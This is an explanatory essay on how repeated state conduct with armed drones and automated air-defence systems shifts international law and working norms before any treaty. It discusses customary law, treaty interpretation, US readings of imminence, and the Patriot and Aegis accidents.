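# How the use of drones and AI systems changes legal and moral standards before a treaty exists

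## The rules at stake and how repeated conduct can change them

International law is the body of rules that states accept as binding on one another. Most of it comes from treaties, which bind the states that join them, and from customary international law, which is unwritten and forms when states generally behave in a certain way and accept that behaviour as law. Both develop slowly. Negotiations over a new weapon can take decades and may never produce a treaty. In the meantime, states often use the weapon for years and repeatedly explain why they think its use is lawful.

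In the years before a treaty exists, practice can change what an existing rule means without a change to its text. Practice is what states, armed forces or companies repeatedly do, including what they say to justify it. It can also shift norms, the shared standards of appropriate conduct that may or may not be law. Armed drones, aircraft that a crew flies from a distance, are a well-documented recent case. The United States has used them since 2002 to kill people far from any conventional battlefield, under rules that states wrote without such aircraft in mind. This use put particular pressure on two of those rules. One is imminence, the requirement that an attack be about to happen before a state may use force to prevent it. The other allows attacks on civilians only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Armed forces are now adopting AI software that proposes targets, and companies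 are releasing AI agents, systems that use tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision. As with drones, the use of these systems has moved faster than the writing of rules for them.

### One strike and three bodies of law

On 21 May 2016, an American drone strike on a car in Pakistan's Balochistan province killed the Afghan Taliban leader Akhtar Mansour and his driver. Pakistan protested that the strike violated its sovereignty. John Kerry, then US Secretary of State, said that Mansour had posed a continuing, imminent threat to American personnel in Afghanistan. Three bodies of law are relevant to this dispute.

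The United Nations Charter governs whether a state may use force on another's territory. Article 2(4) prohibits states from using or threatening force against another state's territory or independence. The Charter has two exceptions. The Security Council may authorise force under Chapter VII, and Article 51 preserves an "inherent" right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". *The International Law Framework Regulating the Use of Armed Drones* (2016) explains that Article 2(4) does not apply to a strike if the territorial state's highest authorities agreed to it freely and in advance and the strike stays within the limits they set. Pakistan once gave the United States such consent but later withdrew it. Once consent is withdrawn, the striking state needs another justification.

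States usually invoke self-defence to justify using force. The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, requires an armed attack of a certain gravity before a state can do so. The response must be necessary and proportionate to halting or repelling that attack, so a strike that only punishes an attack already over is an unlawful reprisal. The law is less settled on whether a state may strike before an attack begins (anticipatory self-defence). *Changes in the Law of Self-Defence?* (Schmidt and Trenta, 2018) traces how the Court has avoided ruling on that point, which left governments to argue over how near an attack must be.

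The law of armed conflict, also known as international humanitarian law, governs whom and what the parties to a conflict may attack. For the Balochistan strike, the questions are whether the conflict in Afghanistan extended to a road in Pakistan, whether Mansour's role made him a lawful target, and whether the driver was taking a direct part in hostilities. Unless he was, the driver was protected as a civilian. Human rights law protects the right to life, and outside armed conflict it generally allows a state to kill only as a last resort against an immediate danger to life. Lawyers dispute how far human rights law binds a state that strikes from the air in territory it does not control.

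A strike is lawful only if it passes every one of these tests that applies, which is the central argument of *The International Law Framework Regulating the Use of Armed Drones*. A valid plea of self-defence does not excuse a breach of humanitarian law. Even if Pakistan had still been consenting, it could not have waived the driver's right to life, because a state owes the obligation to respect that right both to the individual and to every other party to the treaty. If states come to accept a looser idea of imminence, the answer under the Charter will change, but the driver's legal position will stay the same.

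### How conduct becomes custom

Conduct can change the law without a new treaty by creating or altering a customary rule, or by settling what the words of an existing treaty mean. The International Law Commission, a body of lawyers that the UN General Assembly set up to codify and develop international law, wrote a guide to each. Its *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018) cover custom, and its *Draft conclusions on subsequent agreements and subsequent practice* (2018) cover treaties. Neither text binds states, but international courts give the Commission's findings on custom particular weight.

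A customary rule exists only where there is a general practice and states believe that the practice is legally required or permitted. This belief is called *opinio juris*. The United Nations commentary gives the example of the red carpet for visiting heads of state, which creates no customary rule because governments roll it out from habit, without thinking the law requires it. Belief without a general practice is only an aspiration. An investigator has to find evidence for each element separately, so a hundred drone strikes cannot by themselves show that any state thought them lawful.

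The conduct of any state organ, including the army, parliament and courts, can count as practice that contributes to customary law. Practice includes statements as well as physical acts, so a diplomatic protest counts. Other governments must know of the conduct, although the public need not, so a covert strike adds nothing to custom until other states learn of it. Each state's record must also be assessed as a whole, and its practice carries less weight if its foreign ministry condemns abroad what its own air force does.

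The practice must also be general, meaning sufficiently widespread and representative, as well as consistent. The Commission deliberately set no numerical threshold. A rule about diplomatic relations may need very wide support because every state conducts them, whereas a situation that rarely arises may leave only a few instances to examine. In the *Fisheries* case of 1951, the International Court of Justice found no general rule setting a ten-mile limit for lines that close off the mouths of bays, because practice was inconsistent. Some states used the supposed ten-mile limit and others used different ones.

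*North Sea Continental Shelf* (1969) is the judgment that lawyers cite most on these points. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to divide the seabed with West Germany by equidistance, along a line equally far from the two coasts. A 1958 convention contained this method, but West Germany had never ratified it, so its neighbours had to argue that the method had become custom. The Court accepted that a treaty rule can become custom and that a short time does not in itself prevent this (the convention had been in force for less than five years). But even over a short period, practice had to be "both extensive and virtually uniform", include the states whose interests the rule specially affected, and show that states believed the law required it.

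The neighbours' evidence, about fifteen boundaries that followed equidistance, did not meet this standard. More than half of the states concerned had joined the convention or soon did, so they were presumably applying the treaty, and there was no evidence that the rest thought the method compulsory. The Court in effect allowed extensive practice to make up for a short period of time. The Commission follows the Court but insists that some time must pass because there is, in the words of the United Nations commentary, "no such thing as 'instant custom'".

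The Commission's examples of "specially affected states" include states on both sides of an activity, such as coastal states and flag states for navigation, or states that export capital and states that receive it. The Commission says the term does not refer to relative power, although it is easily misread as "states that matter". By the logic of the examples, a rule on cross-border drone strikes specially affects the states where the missiles land at least as much as the states that fire them.

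The political scientists Schmidt and Trenta, drawing on the scholar Ian Hurd, argue that states have less equal influence in practice. The strongest states, in their view, shape the dominant readings of international law because their practice persuades most when meanings are in dispute. This is compatible with the Commission's account of what a judge ought to count, since Schmidt and Trenta describe what tends to happen between governments, and most uses of force never come before a judge.

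The clearest evidence of *opinio juris* is an express public statement that the law permits, requires or forbids the conduct. Conduct that states follow only for convenience does not establish a rule. In the *Asylum* case of 1950, Colombia relied on a Latin American practice of sheltering political fugitives in embassies, but the Court found that political expediency had influenced the practice too much to show a rule. Conduct that goes against a state's interests is better evidence than conduct that serves them, which makes it harder to base a permissive rule on the acts of states that benefit from it.

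The belief must also exist among both the states that act and those in a position to react. Under the United Nations conclusions, acceptance must be broad and representative, with little or no objection, but it need not be unanimous. A state can be exempt from a rule if it objects clearly and persistently while the rule is still forming and makes its objection known to other states. Lawyers call such a state a persistent objector. A state that first objects after the rule has formed is still bound by it. If a significant number of states object while the rule is forming, it does not become law.

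### How conduct changes the reading of a treaty

The other way works on a treaty's meaning and leaves its text in place. Under Article 31(3)(b) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), anyone who interprets a treaty must take account of subsequent practice: conduct under the treaty that shows its parties' agreement on what it means. The International Law Commission sets out roughly these steps:

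1. The conduct must be that of a party applying the treaty in good faith. A manifest misapplication does not qualify.
2. It must reflect a position on what the treaty means. States sometimes make a practical arrangement, or suspend a rule for a while, without meaning to interpret anything.
3. The parties must share an understanding, know of it and accept it. This covers all the parties, though some may accept by silence what others do.
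4. The interpreter then decides how much weight the practice deserves, and clear, specific and repeated conduct weighs more.

Under Article 32 of the same convention, an interpreter may still consult practice that fails the third step as a "supplementary" aid, but does not have to.

Military practice can change how a treaty is interpreted. Under a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, medical units "shall" display the red cross or red crescent. After attackers in Afghanistan sought out marked ambulances, Germany, Belgium, France, the United Kingdom, Canada and the United States decided to cover the emblem. The International Law Commission treats this as practice that may confirm a margin of discretion in exceptional circumstances, although the text still reads "shall". Another 1977 protocol requires attackers to take "feasible precautions" to spare civilians but does not define the phrase.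 A definition from a 1980 treaty on mines ("practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances) spread through national military manuals and became the general one.

On 21 May 2026, the International Court of Justice gave another example of how far the interpretation of a treaty can go beyond its words. It advised, by ten votes to four, that a 1948 labour convention protects the right to strike, although the convention never mentions strikes. In *The Right Result, the Wrong Reasoning?*, Pradhan (2026) agrees with the outcome but questions how the Court reached it.

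How close to unanimous the parties' practice must be depends partly on which court or tribunal is deciding. In *Loizidou v. Turkey* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights found a "uniform and consistent" practice while acknowledging that two states were possible exceptions. A World Trade Organization panel was stricter. The European Communities had told it that 76 members calculated anti-dumping duties differently from the United States. The panel answered that even if this were true, it would show only that a considerable number of members had taken a different approach. At least one other government also contested the European view. An arbitral tribunal on German external debts refused to find a tacit understanding because one agency, the Bank of England, had taken a different position from the others.

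Interpretation through practice also has limits. The International Law Commission's original draft of the Vienna Convention contained an article 38 that would have allowed parties to modify a treaty through practice alone. The diplomats at the conference deleted it by 53 votes to 15, with 26 abstentions. Many scholars think that modification by practice remains possible, and in 2009 the International Court of Justice remarked that practice can produce "a departure from the original intent". Courts have mostly avoided going further. The Commission concludes that the possibility "has not been generally recognized" and presumes that parties who agree on an application of their treaty mean to interpret it rather than modify it. As a result, courts that hesitate to accept amendment by conduct still give the parties considerable room to interpret a treaty, sometimes beyond the ordinary meaning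 of its words.

### When silence counts

Most governments say nothing about most events, so both ways of changing the law depend heavily on how silence is interpreted. Acquiescence is silence that legally counts as consent because a reaction was called for and possible. A reaction is typically called for when the conduct affects the silent state's own rights or interests. It is possible when that state knows of the conduct, or must have known because of the publicity around it, and has had the time and ability to respond. According to the United Nations commentary, these conditions are meant to exclude silence unrelated to whether the conduct was lawful.

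In the classic case, decided in 1962, the International Court of Justice held Thailand to a map that put the temple of Preah Vihear on the Cambodian side of the border. French officials had drawn the map, and the authorities of Siam, as Thailand was then called, received it and did not object for decades. The Court reasoned that a state that disagreed would have said so within a reasonable period. An arbitral court reached a similar result in the *Beagle Channel* case of 1977. Chile had openly exercised authority over certain islands, and Argentina knew this but stayed silent, which tended to confirm Chile's reading of their 1881 treaty. Argentina had published maps showing its own view, but it still needed to respond to Chile's conduct.

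Courts are reluctant to treat a state's silence as acceptance of another state's conduct. Nigeria policed villages around Lake Chad and ran schools and courts there, on land that a treaty had given to Cameroon. In 2002 the International Court of Justice refused to treat Cameroon's conduct as consent to a transfer. The International Law Commission derives from that judgment a strong presumption that silence about conduct contrary to a boundary treaty is not acceptance. Applying the same reasoning to the use of force is an extrapolation, but if it holds, a state that ignores a plainly unlawful strike concedes less than a state that ignores a strike whose legality as self-defence is disputed. Governments also do not have to monitor each other's domestic affairs. Tribunals have been reluctant to expect a state to protest against another state's parliamentary debates or court judgments, even when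 its own diplomats knew of them.

This makes silence about drones hard to interpret. Silence counts as *opinio juris* only when a government keeps quiet because it agrees with the strike, but a government may also keep quiet because it depends on the striking state for aid or because it consented in secret.

### What the conduct of companies is worth

Companies build much of the technology and increasingly write the terms on which armed forces use it, but their conduct has no direct weight in the formation of law. Under the UN International Law Commission's conclusions on custom, the conduct of corporations, private individuals, charities and armed groups neither creates nor expresses a customary rule. The Commission's conclusions on treaties have the same effect. They give the example of a dispute before the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal involving settlements between Iran's central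 bank and private American banks. The tribunal attributed the central bank's conduct to Iran but refused to attribute the American banks' conduct to the United States, so the settlements could not show an agreement between the two states.

Corporate conduct can still matter indirectly. When a company exercises governmental authority on a state's behalf, its conduct counts as the state's for this purpose. A private act can also become significant once governments endorse it or object to it. Some conduct that looks commercial is itself state conduct, since the Commission lists "commercial activities" and guidance to the private sector among the functions through which a state acts. When a defence ministry signs a contract for targeting software, that is state conduct, but the company's usage policy is not, even if many ministries have to follow it. The signature may not be evidence of *opinio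 juris*, since a ministry may accept a restriction because the price is good rather than because it believes the law requires it.

### Breach, new reading, new rule

When a state does something that an existing rule appears to forbid, there are three possible outcomes, which public debate often confuses. The conduct may be a breach, which leaves the law as it was. It may contribute to a new interpretation, in which the rule remains but one of its terms comes to cover more or less than before. Or it may help to form a new rule that replaces the old one or sits beside it. The twelve-mile territorial sea is an example of a new rule. It gained ground while some states held to limits of three, four or six miles, and it could not have come from reinterpreting those limits because they were fixed numbers.

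In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice set out the main distinction between conduct that breaches a customary rule and conduct that may help change it. The United States had mined Nicaraguan harbours and supported the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government, and it invoked the collective self-defence of Nicaragua's neighbours. The Court held that the many interventions by states in support of foreign rebels had not by then produced a right to intervene. It reasoned that a rule can survive without perfect compliance, and that courts should generally treat inconsistent conduct as a breach, not as the first sign of a new rule. If a state defends its conduct by appealing to an exception within the rule, the effect is "to confirm rather than to weaken the rule", even when the appeal fails. But the Court accepted that a state claiming a new right,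 or an unprecedented exception, may help change custom if other states come to share the claim in principle.

Kerry's statement about Mansour confirms the existing ban on force. He cited an imminent threat, which is a self-defence argument, and did not claim a separate right to kill hostile leaders wherever they are. If that defence was sound, the strike did not breach the Charter, and even if it was unsound, the breach left the ban formally intact.

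A state can affirm a rule and loosen it at the same time. Each time a government claims self-defence against an "imminent" attack, it affirms that force otherwise needs a justification, but it also proposes a meaning for "imminent". If other states accept that meaning, the exception grows even though they all still endorse the rule. Schmidt and Trenta argue that the law of self-defence has evolved this way, through changes in how states interpret its conditions on timing rather than changes to the law itself.

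The distinction between a wide reading and a new rule has legal consequences, though it may matter mostly to lawyers, since the person in the car dies under either. The International Law Commission accepts that the line between interpretation and modification is sometimes "difficult, if not impossible, to fix". A new reading must remain a plausible account of the old words, and later conduct can narrow it again. It also leaves the rule's other conditions in force, so a state with a broad notion of imminence must still show that its strike was necessary and proportionate. A new rule would bring its own conditions. It would also be harder to establish here, because Schmidt and Trenta count the ban on force among the peremptory norms, from which no state may depart, and under the Vienna Convention only another peremptory norm can modify one.

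### An invented case

Suppose that over six years 12 of the UN's 193 member states send armed drones across a border to destroy armed groups' rocket launchers. These 12 states argue that Article 51 allows force against any attack expected within thirty days. Another 25 states protest, including 7 of the 10 where the strikes landed. The other 156 say nothing. Has the law changed?

The first question is whether the practice of the twelve states supports a customary rule. Three of them never admitted their strikes, and if other governments only suspect them, those three do not count for now. Nine states remain. For two of these, a private firm flew the drones on government orders. Those strikes count as state conduct, but the "thirty-day standard" on the firm's website does not. Five of the nine states hit launchers that were hours from firing, so they did not need the thirty-day claim and set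 no precedent for it. That leaves only four states that have done what the supposed rule permits.

It is also unclear how many states the four should be compared with. Perhaps only 30 states own such drones and face such groups, in which case 193 is the wrong number to use. Four out of 30 is still weak support for the claim, though the restraint of the others is evidence against it only if they held back deliberately. The specially affected states include the ten where missiles fell, and most of those ten objected. Six years is not too short a time for repeated conduct to change a rule.

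On *opinio juris*, the nine states that acted openly all asserted a legal right, which is good evidence of their own belief. Assuming they reported their strikes to the Security Council, as Article 51 requires, the 156 silent states all knew of them. Three of the 156 were hit by missiles, which plainly called for a reaction. Yet if one of the three had secretly consented, the strike on it did not engage Article 2(4), and its silence has no bearing on the thirty-day question. Whether the other 153 were called on to react is arguable. Every state has an interest in the ban on force, but a reaction is usually called for when a state's own rights are harmed, and most of the 153 suffered no such harm. On these facts, no customary rule has formed.

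The treaty test leads to the same result more quickly. All 193 states are parties to the Charter, and 25 of them reject the reading, so the parties have not agreed on it. An interpreter could still consult the nine states' conduct as a supplementary aid, but with modest weight. Strikes that fail the existing test of self-defence are breaches, and the legal justifications states gave for them confirm the ban.

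Different numbers do not produce a formula:

| Version | Acting | Openly accepting | Protesting | Silent | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 | 0 | 25, including 7 of the 10 states struck | 156 | No custom and no agreed reading |
| Many users | 40 | 0 | 10, all of them states struck | 143 | Custom very doubtful, no agreed reading |
| Few users | 12 | 10, all of them states struck | 0 | 171 | The best case for a new reading |

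The version with 40 users has more than three times as many acting states as the version with 12 and fewer than half the original number of protests. It is still weaker than the last version, because every state that bore the strikes rejected them. In the last version, those ten states told the Security Council that Article 51 permitted the strikes, which is the kind of acceptance that counts under both tests. Even that result could change with the facts. If all twelve users had acted in secret, the 171 silences would not be evidence of acceptance. If one large state had protested each time, a judge as strict as the trade panel would find no agreement, though a judge following the approach in *Loizidou* might still find one. And if the twelve had claimed a year instead of thirty days, the same pattern of support would look less like a reading of "if an armed attack occurs" and more like an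 amendment.

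## How routine use sets working standards outside the law

In the hypothetical case, six years of strikes did not change the law. During that time, however, the twelve air forces would have trained crews, written checklists and bought software on the assumption that an attack thirty days away is close enough to act against. These practices would not create a customary rule, and foreign ministries would never see most of them, but they would largely determine what an officer does on an ordinary shift.

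Most research on norms describes shared standards that come out of debate, as campaigners persuade governments and governments negotiate. The political scientists Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss argue in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (2018) that standards of appropriate conduct also form while people develop, test, train with and use a weapon, often before anyone has debated it. They call this "silent norm-making" in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms* (2022).

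### Fundamental and procedural norms

Bode and Huelss distinguish fundamental norms from procedural norms. Fundamental norms concern what is right, such as human rights, the ban on force and the public expectation that somebody answers for a killing. Procedural norms concern what works inside a particular organisation, such as efficiency, obedience to orders or keeping one's own troops alive. Bode and Huelss adapted the distinction from the political scientist Antje Wiener, who sorts norms into fundamental norms, organising principles and standardised procedures. As they read Wiener's scheme, procedures are the most specific of the three, provoke the least moral dispute, and merely carry out the norms above them. They think procedures can also shape the norms above them. Hardly anyone objects to a procedure on moral grounds, so it can take on moral content without much notice.

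Operating procedures can determine what a law means in practice while its wording stays the same, as happened with a US statute on missile defence. According to *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), US law has since 1987 barred missile defence systems from lethal fire "except by affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". This sets a fundamental norm, that a person must decide, but nobody ever defined an affirmative decision. To operate the Patriot, a ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft, the Army's engineers and officers therefore had to settle who would sit at the console, what the screen would show, and whether the machine would fire unless someone stopped it. They did so largely with heavy missile attacks in mind, where speed matters, and crews then learned the resulting procedure in training as the way to operate a Patriot. Hawley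 (2017), an engineering psychologist who led the Army's efforts to keep Patriot crews alert, concluded that little more than "a warm body at the system's control station" satisfies the requirement.

Legal texts leave many gaps of this kind. A 2012 Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force without saying what level is appropriate. The duty to take "feasible precautions" also leaves room for interpretation. If an armed force organises its air defence so that a crew has six seconds to act, a check that takes a minute is no longer feasible. This is one way a procedure that nobody intended as a legal interpretation might affect how the law is interpreted. This extends Bode and Huelss's argument, and a court could answer that the state created the time pressure itself.

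A procedure can also become a new standard rather than add detail to an existing one. Bode and Huelss give the example of protecting one's own troops, which armed forces value because it is efficient and the public values because it seems right. Once both groups value it, a weapon that keeps soldiers out of danger looks legitimate as well as useful.

### Why drone strikes could become routine without becoming custom

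Bode and Huelss accept that American drone practice falls far short of customary law because it is not dense enough and lacks *opinio juris*. The point about density is stronger. The United States has repeatedly claimed a legal right to strike, as Kerry did after Mansour's death, so the doubt about *opinio juris* is about whether other states also believed the strikes were lawful.

Bode and Huelss hold that the drone strikes created a status quo that is difficult to challenge. The promise of "surgical" strikes at no risk to American troops gave drones a public justification that did not depend on their legality. In a 2013 poll that Bode and Huelss cite, 75 per cent of American voters approved of drone strikes on people and other targets "deemed a threat to the US". Other governments now have the same latitude. The burden of argument probably also shifts to objectors, who have to explain why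 armed forces should give up a tool that they already own and that voters like.

By 2022, according to Bode and Huelss, states agreed considerably less on the content of the core legal rules on the use of force than they had ten years earlier, because drone use had led to competing interpretations of those rules. *Contesting Use of Force Norms Through Technological Practices* (Bode 2023) gives one example, the claim that a state may strike inside a country whose government is "unwilling or unable" to deal with a threat.

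The claim that drone strikes are now harder to challenge is more modest than a claim that the law has changed, but it is harder to check because it requires comparing the present with a world in which the United States never carried out such strikes.

In the later *Practice-Based and Public-Deliberative Normativity*, Bode (2023) explains how repetition might have this effect by linking normality, the sense of what people usually do, with normativity, the sense of what they ought to do. For example, a new gunner might join a unit that has operated its system automatically for ten years. The gunner would never have seen the system work any other way, and the instructors would teach the usual way as the correct one. Someone who wanted to check each target by hand would look slow or badly trained. Bode finds that a reduced human role in decisions to use force has come to seem both "normal" and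 "appropriate" in this way. In UN talks on autonomous weapons, some states ignore this development, others distance themselves from it, and others acknowledge it openly.

### What air defence crews could know and do

The main evidence comes from air defence, which armed forces began to automate decades before those talks. At least 89 armed forces operate systems that detect, track and shoot down aircraft and missiles. Bode and the political scientist Tom Watts catalogued 28 of these systems for AutoNorms, a project on autonomous weapons that Bode led. Eleven are close-in weapons, which are the last defence of a ship or base. Another eleven protect a wider area, and six intercept ballistic missiles.

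Close-in weapons spread from the 1970s because existing defences reacted too slowly to low-flying anti-ship missiles. In automatic mode, several reportedly take about six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it. Bode and Watts doubt that anyone can deliberate and, if necessary, call off the shot in that time. The figures in their catalogue come partly from manufacturers' marketing, and outsiders know little about crews' rules for using the systems. The catalogue is therefore better evidence of the systems' capabilities than of how often crews use them.

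To find out what happens at the console, Bode and Watts turned to five accidents, which had left a fuller public record.

| Aircraft shot down | System | Time the crew had | What the crew lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, July 1988 (290 dead) | Aegis, on the USS Vincennes | About four minutes | A correct reading of the aircraft's altitude |
| British Tornado and US Navy F-18, March and April 2003 (3 dead) | Patriot | About one minute for the Tornado | Knowledge of the system's recognised faults |
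| Malaysia Airlines 17, July 2014 (298 dead) | Buk | Unknown | Support from a command vehicle and civil air traffic data |
| Ukraine International 752, January 2020 (176 dead) | Tor-M1 | About ten seconds | A wider picture of air traffic and a working line to superiors |

The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off. The Navy had loosened its rules for opening fire after an Iraqi jet hit another American ship and killed 37 sailors. Aegis, the ship's combat system, gave the airliner one track number, then automatically switched it to another and reassigned the old number to an American jet landing on a carrier. The captain did not know the numbers had changed. His crew told him that the approaching aircraft was descending, as an attacker might, although the Pentagon's inquiry found that the system showed it climbing. The captain of the USS Sides, a nearby frigate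 without Aegis, saw the same radar data and held fire because the aircraft was not behaving like a warplane. Even so, specialists on the Sides identified its civilian transponder code only around the time the Vincennes launched its missiles.

In the Patriot cases, the software itself was wrong. It classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the Tornado did not answer the electronic query meant to identify friendly aircraft. The classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. In automatic mode, once an operator switches a Patriot to "ready", it can fire without further human action, so the crew has only a few seconds to veto a launch. The Army trusted this mode so much that it had cut training and assigned less experienced people to the crews. A 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out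 of training made the decision on the Tornado. Two of the Patriot's eleven engagements in that campaign destroyed friendly aircraft.

The five accidents do not support the argument equally well. Bode and Watts acknowledge that nobody outside knows how much the Buk's crew had left to automation. The Tor-M1's crew probably fired manually, since an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the software is unlikely to have misclassified it. On the Vincennes, the crew misread a correct display, so the problem was not excessive trust in the machine. The argument therefore depends mostly on the evidence from the Patriot. Because all five cases are failures, they cannot show how often operators in ordinary service rightly question the machine.

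### How a smaller human role came to seem acceptable

Bode and Watts find that upgrades moved tasks to the software a few at a time, and operators went from controlling the weapon to supervising it. They find no moment at which anyone decided to reduce the operator's role. The remaining job is small but extremely difficult. An operator has almost nothing to do for long stretches, then has seconds to judge whether the system has made a mistake, without being able to see how it reached its result. After accidents, officials tended to blame human error, which drew attention away from how the work was divided between operator and software. States kept adding automation, and Bode and Watts infer that these states have tacitly accepted the operator's reduced role as appropriate.

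The American forces' responses to their accidents complicate this inference. The Navy began a seven-year research project and redesigned the Aegis displays to remove obvious sources of error. After 2003, Patriot crews needed specific permission from the Air Force's controlling authority before they could fire. According to Hawley, this "took Patriot out of the fight", because ballistic missiles leave too little time to ask. The military gave a decision back to people even though this weakened its missile defence, which is hard to explain if the smaller human role had already become the accepted standard. The evidence on training and testing supports Bode and Watts better. Training became slightly longer but stayed much the same in kind, and a series of tests meant partly to secure human control did not run as planned and changed little.

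Later AutoNorms publications cover more than air defence. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, a policy brief by Bode, discusses loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find something to attack. People usually approve each strike, but some of these weapons appear able to attack without approval, much as an air defence system can switch to automatic mode. *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) compares the approaches of China, Russia and the United States. It concludes that their differences make agreement difficult in a UN forum that works by consensus, and that without a treaty their practices will continue to shape how much control people keep.

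*Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (Bode, 2025) reports that a public standard had also emerged by 2025, with several international initiatives recognising the need for sufficient human control over the use of force. This is consistent with the air defence findings only if governments can endorse a principle while their armed forces weaken it in practice, and Bode thinks they can. In the European Research Council's *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*, Bode warns that people are reassured by a human "in the loop" who may not understand the situation at the decisive moment. Bode thinks many of the important choices are made during design and testing, because people can change only so much once a system is in use.

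AutoPractices, a follow-on project that ran from June 2024 to December 2025, was based on the premise that if routine can weaken human control, better routines might restore it. Its aim, according to the Center for War Studies (2026), was to find practices that "sustain and strengthen human control".

### Normalization of deviance

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan had already described a similar drift inside a single organisation. She asked why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986, when its engineers had known for years that hot gas was damaging the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. The design allowed for no such damage, but each time it appeared, engineers investigated, found reasons to think that the remaining margin was safe, and formally accepted the risk. Each safe return then became evidence for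 the next decision. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. On her account, the engineers and managers followed NASA's procedures and did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives, but the standard for acceptable risk under those procedures gradually shifted.

The Patriot's history before 2003 looks very similar. Near misses in the 1991 Gulf War and many training exercises had shown that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft worked badly. The Army kept saying that a technical fix for the software's classification errors was close. The Pentagon's Defense Science Board later wrote that it "remains puzzled" why nobody had pushed through a robust repair of the identification equipment. As at NASA, apparent success had encouraged confidence, but the Patriot's success was doubtful. According to official figures, it destroyed 79 per cent of the Scud missiles that Iraq fired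 at Saudi Arabia in 1991, while a congressional report put the system's overall rate below 9 per cent.

Vaughan's case is easier to prove, though, because NASA's engineers had a standard to depart from. Nobody had set an agreed standard for how much a Patriot operator must understand or how many seconds are enough, so there is nothing to measure a departure against. Bode and Huelss also need to show that a standard spread among armed forces that answer to different governments, whereas Vaughan had to explain only one agency and its contractors.

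Vaughan's work also helps to explain why accidents may change so little. An organisation can repair one fault and go on judging other faults in the same way. NASA redesigned the booster joint after Challenger, but then came to treat foam breaking off the fuel tank as routine, until a piece of foam fatally damaged the shuttle Columbia in 2003. Patriot may be another example, since its crews were given new firing rules but their training stayed largely the same.

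### A norm or only a habit?

A shared habit is a norm only if people would expect anyone who departs from it to explain why. Suppose a Patriot officer in 2003 had insisted on checking every target independently. If superiors would have reprimanded the officer or marked the crew down in an exercise, automatic operation was a norm rather than just a habit. Bode and Watts have some evidence that it was a norm. The British defence ministry found that Patriot crews were trained to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and training teaches people how they ought to act. But none of the five accidents involves an officer whom superiors had criticised for trusting the machine too little.

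Speed, rather than a norm, may also explain the small human role. A missile that arrives within seconds leaves no time to deliberate, whatever anyone considers appropriate. If speed is the whole explanation, people should keep a larger role wherever they have more time. Comparing organisations would help to separate the two explanations. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis to study how organisational policy affects automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. If two services face similar threats with similarly automated weapons but give their operators different authority, speed cannot be the whole explanation. Such a difference would also count against the idea that automation spreads a single norm from one armed force to the next.

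Bode and Huelss also describe procedural norms that work against autonomy. Armed forces depend on control and dislike handing it to software, and the US military has cancelled several autonomous programmes after spending heavily on them. Bode and Huelss still expect the pressure to keep up with rivals to outweigh these norms. Their theory would be weakened if armed forces regularly and permanently lengthened the time for decisions after accidents, or if states that bought the same automated systems kept imposing much stricter human checks. The 2003 restriction on the Patriot is one example of such contrary evidence. Official endorsements of human control are weaker evidence, because a defender of the theory can always reply that practice has made the phrase meaningless. Testing that reply would require measuring how long operators have, what information they see and how often they overrule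 the machine, before and after their government endorses the principle. Armed forces publish very little of this information.

Scholars who stress public argument also object that a researcher can too easily read an unspoken norm into any regular behaviour. Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, whose 1998 model of how norms emerge is among those Bode and Huelss criticise, held that norms leave a trail of communication because they prompt people to justify what they do. An unspoken norm leaves much less of this evidence for a researcher to check.

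Wiener's position is closer to Bode and Huelss's than their criticism suggests. In work on contestation, Wiener treats a norm's meaning as always open to dispute and accepts that people's experience and everyday practice shape it. On this view, however, a working standard inside an armed force is only one group's interpretation, and it gains legitimacy when the others it affects have had a chance to contest it. Bode and Huelss reply that this kind of contestation still starts from a norm somebody has stated, and so misses standards that formed without being stated.

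The UN debate contains evidence for both sides. Even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, has suggested that the Phalanx and Iron Dome air defence systems pose no problem of human control. Bode and Watts could take this as a sign of how unremarkable the reduced human role has become. Wiener could answer that the campaign publicly defended its view on the grounds that people limit what such systems fire at and where, and have an opportunity to override them. Others can dispute those reasons, as Bode and Watts do.

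The history of landmines suggests that a weapon can still be challenged after long use. Armed forces used anti-personnel mines widely from the Second World War onwards, public discussion of them began only in the 1970s, and a treaty banned them in 1997. *Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Practical Normativity/Normality*, a related study, cites these dates as a typical delay between the use of a weapon and debate about it. Campaigners and governments still secured a ban after half a century of routine military use, at least for the states that joined the treaty, which do not include the United States, Russia or China.

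## How the United States widened the meaning of an imminent threat

The American reading of imminence changed mostly in writing, whereas air defence crews acquired their working standards with hardly any public discussion. Between 2002 and 2016, US officials explained in strategies, speeches and legal papers what they considered an imminent threat, so anyone can compare the wording. Their explanations departed from a test that dates from the 1840s.

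### The Caroline test

In 1837, an American steamer called the Caroline was carrying men and weapons to rebels fighting British rule in Canada. British forces boarded the ship in American waters, set it on fire and sent it over Niagara Falls. Britain pleaded self-defence. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, replied that self-defence required a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means and no moment for deliberation". Lawyers came to treat his words as the classic statement of when a state may strike first. The legal scholar Noura Erakat explains in *New Imminence in the Time of Obama* (2014) that Webster was setting out the rule he wanted, and that there was too little state practice behind it to make it customary law.

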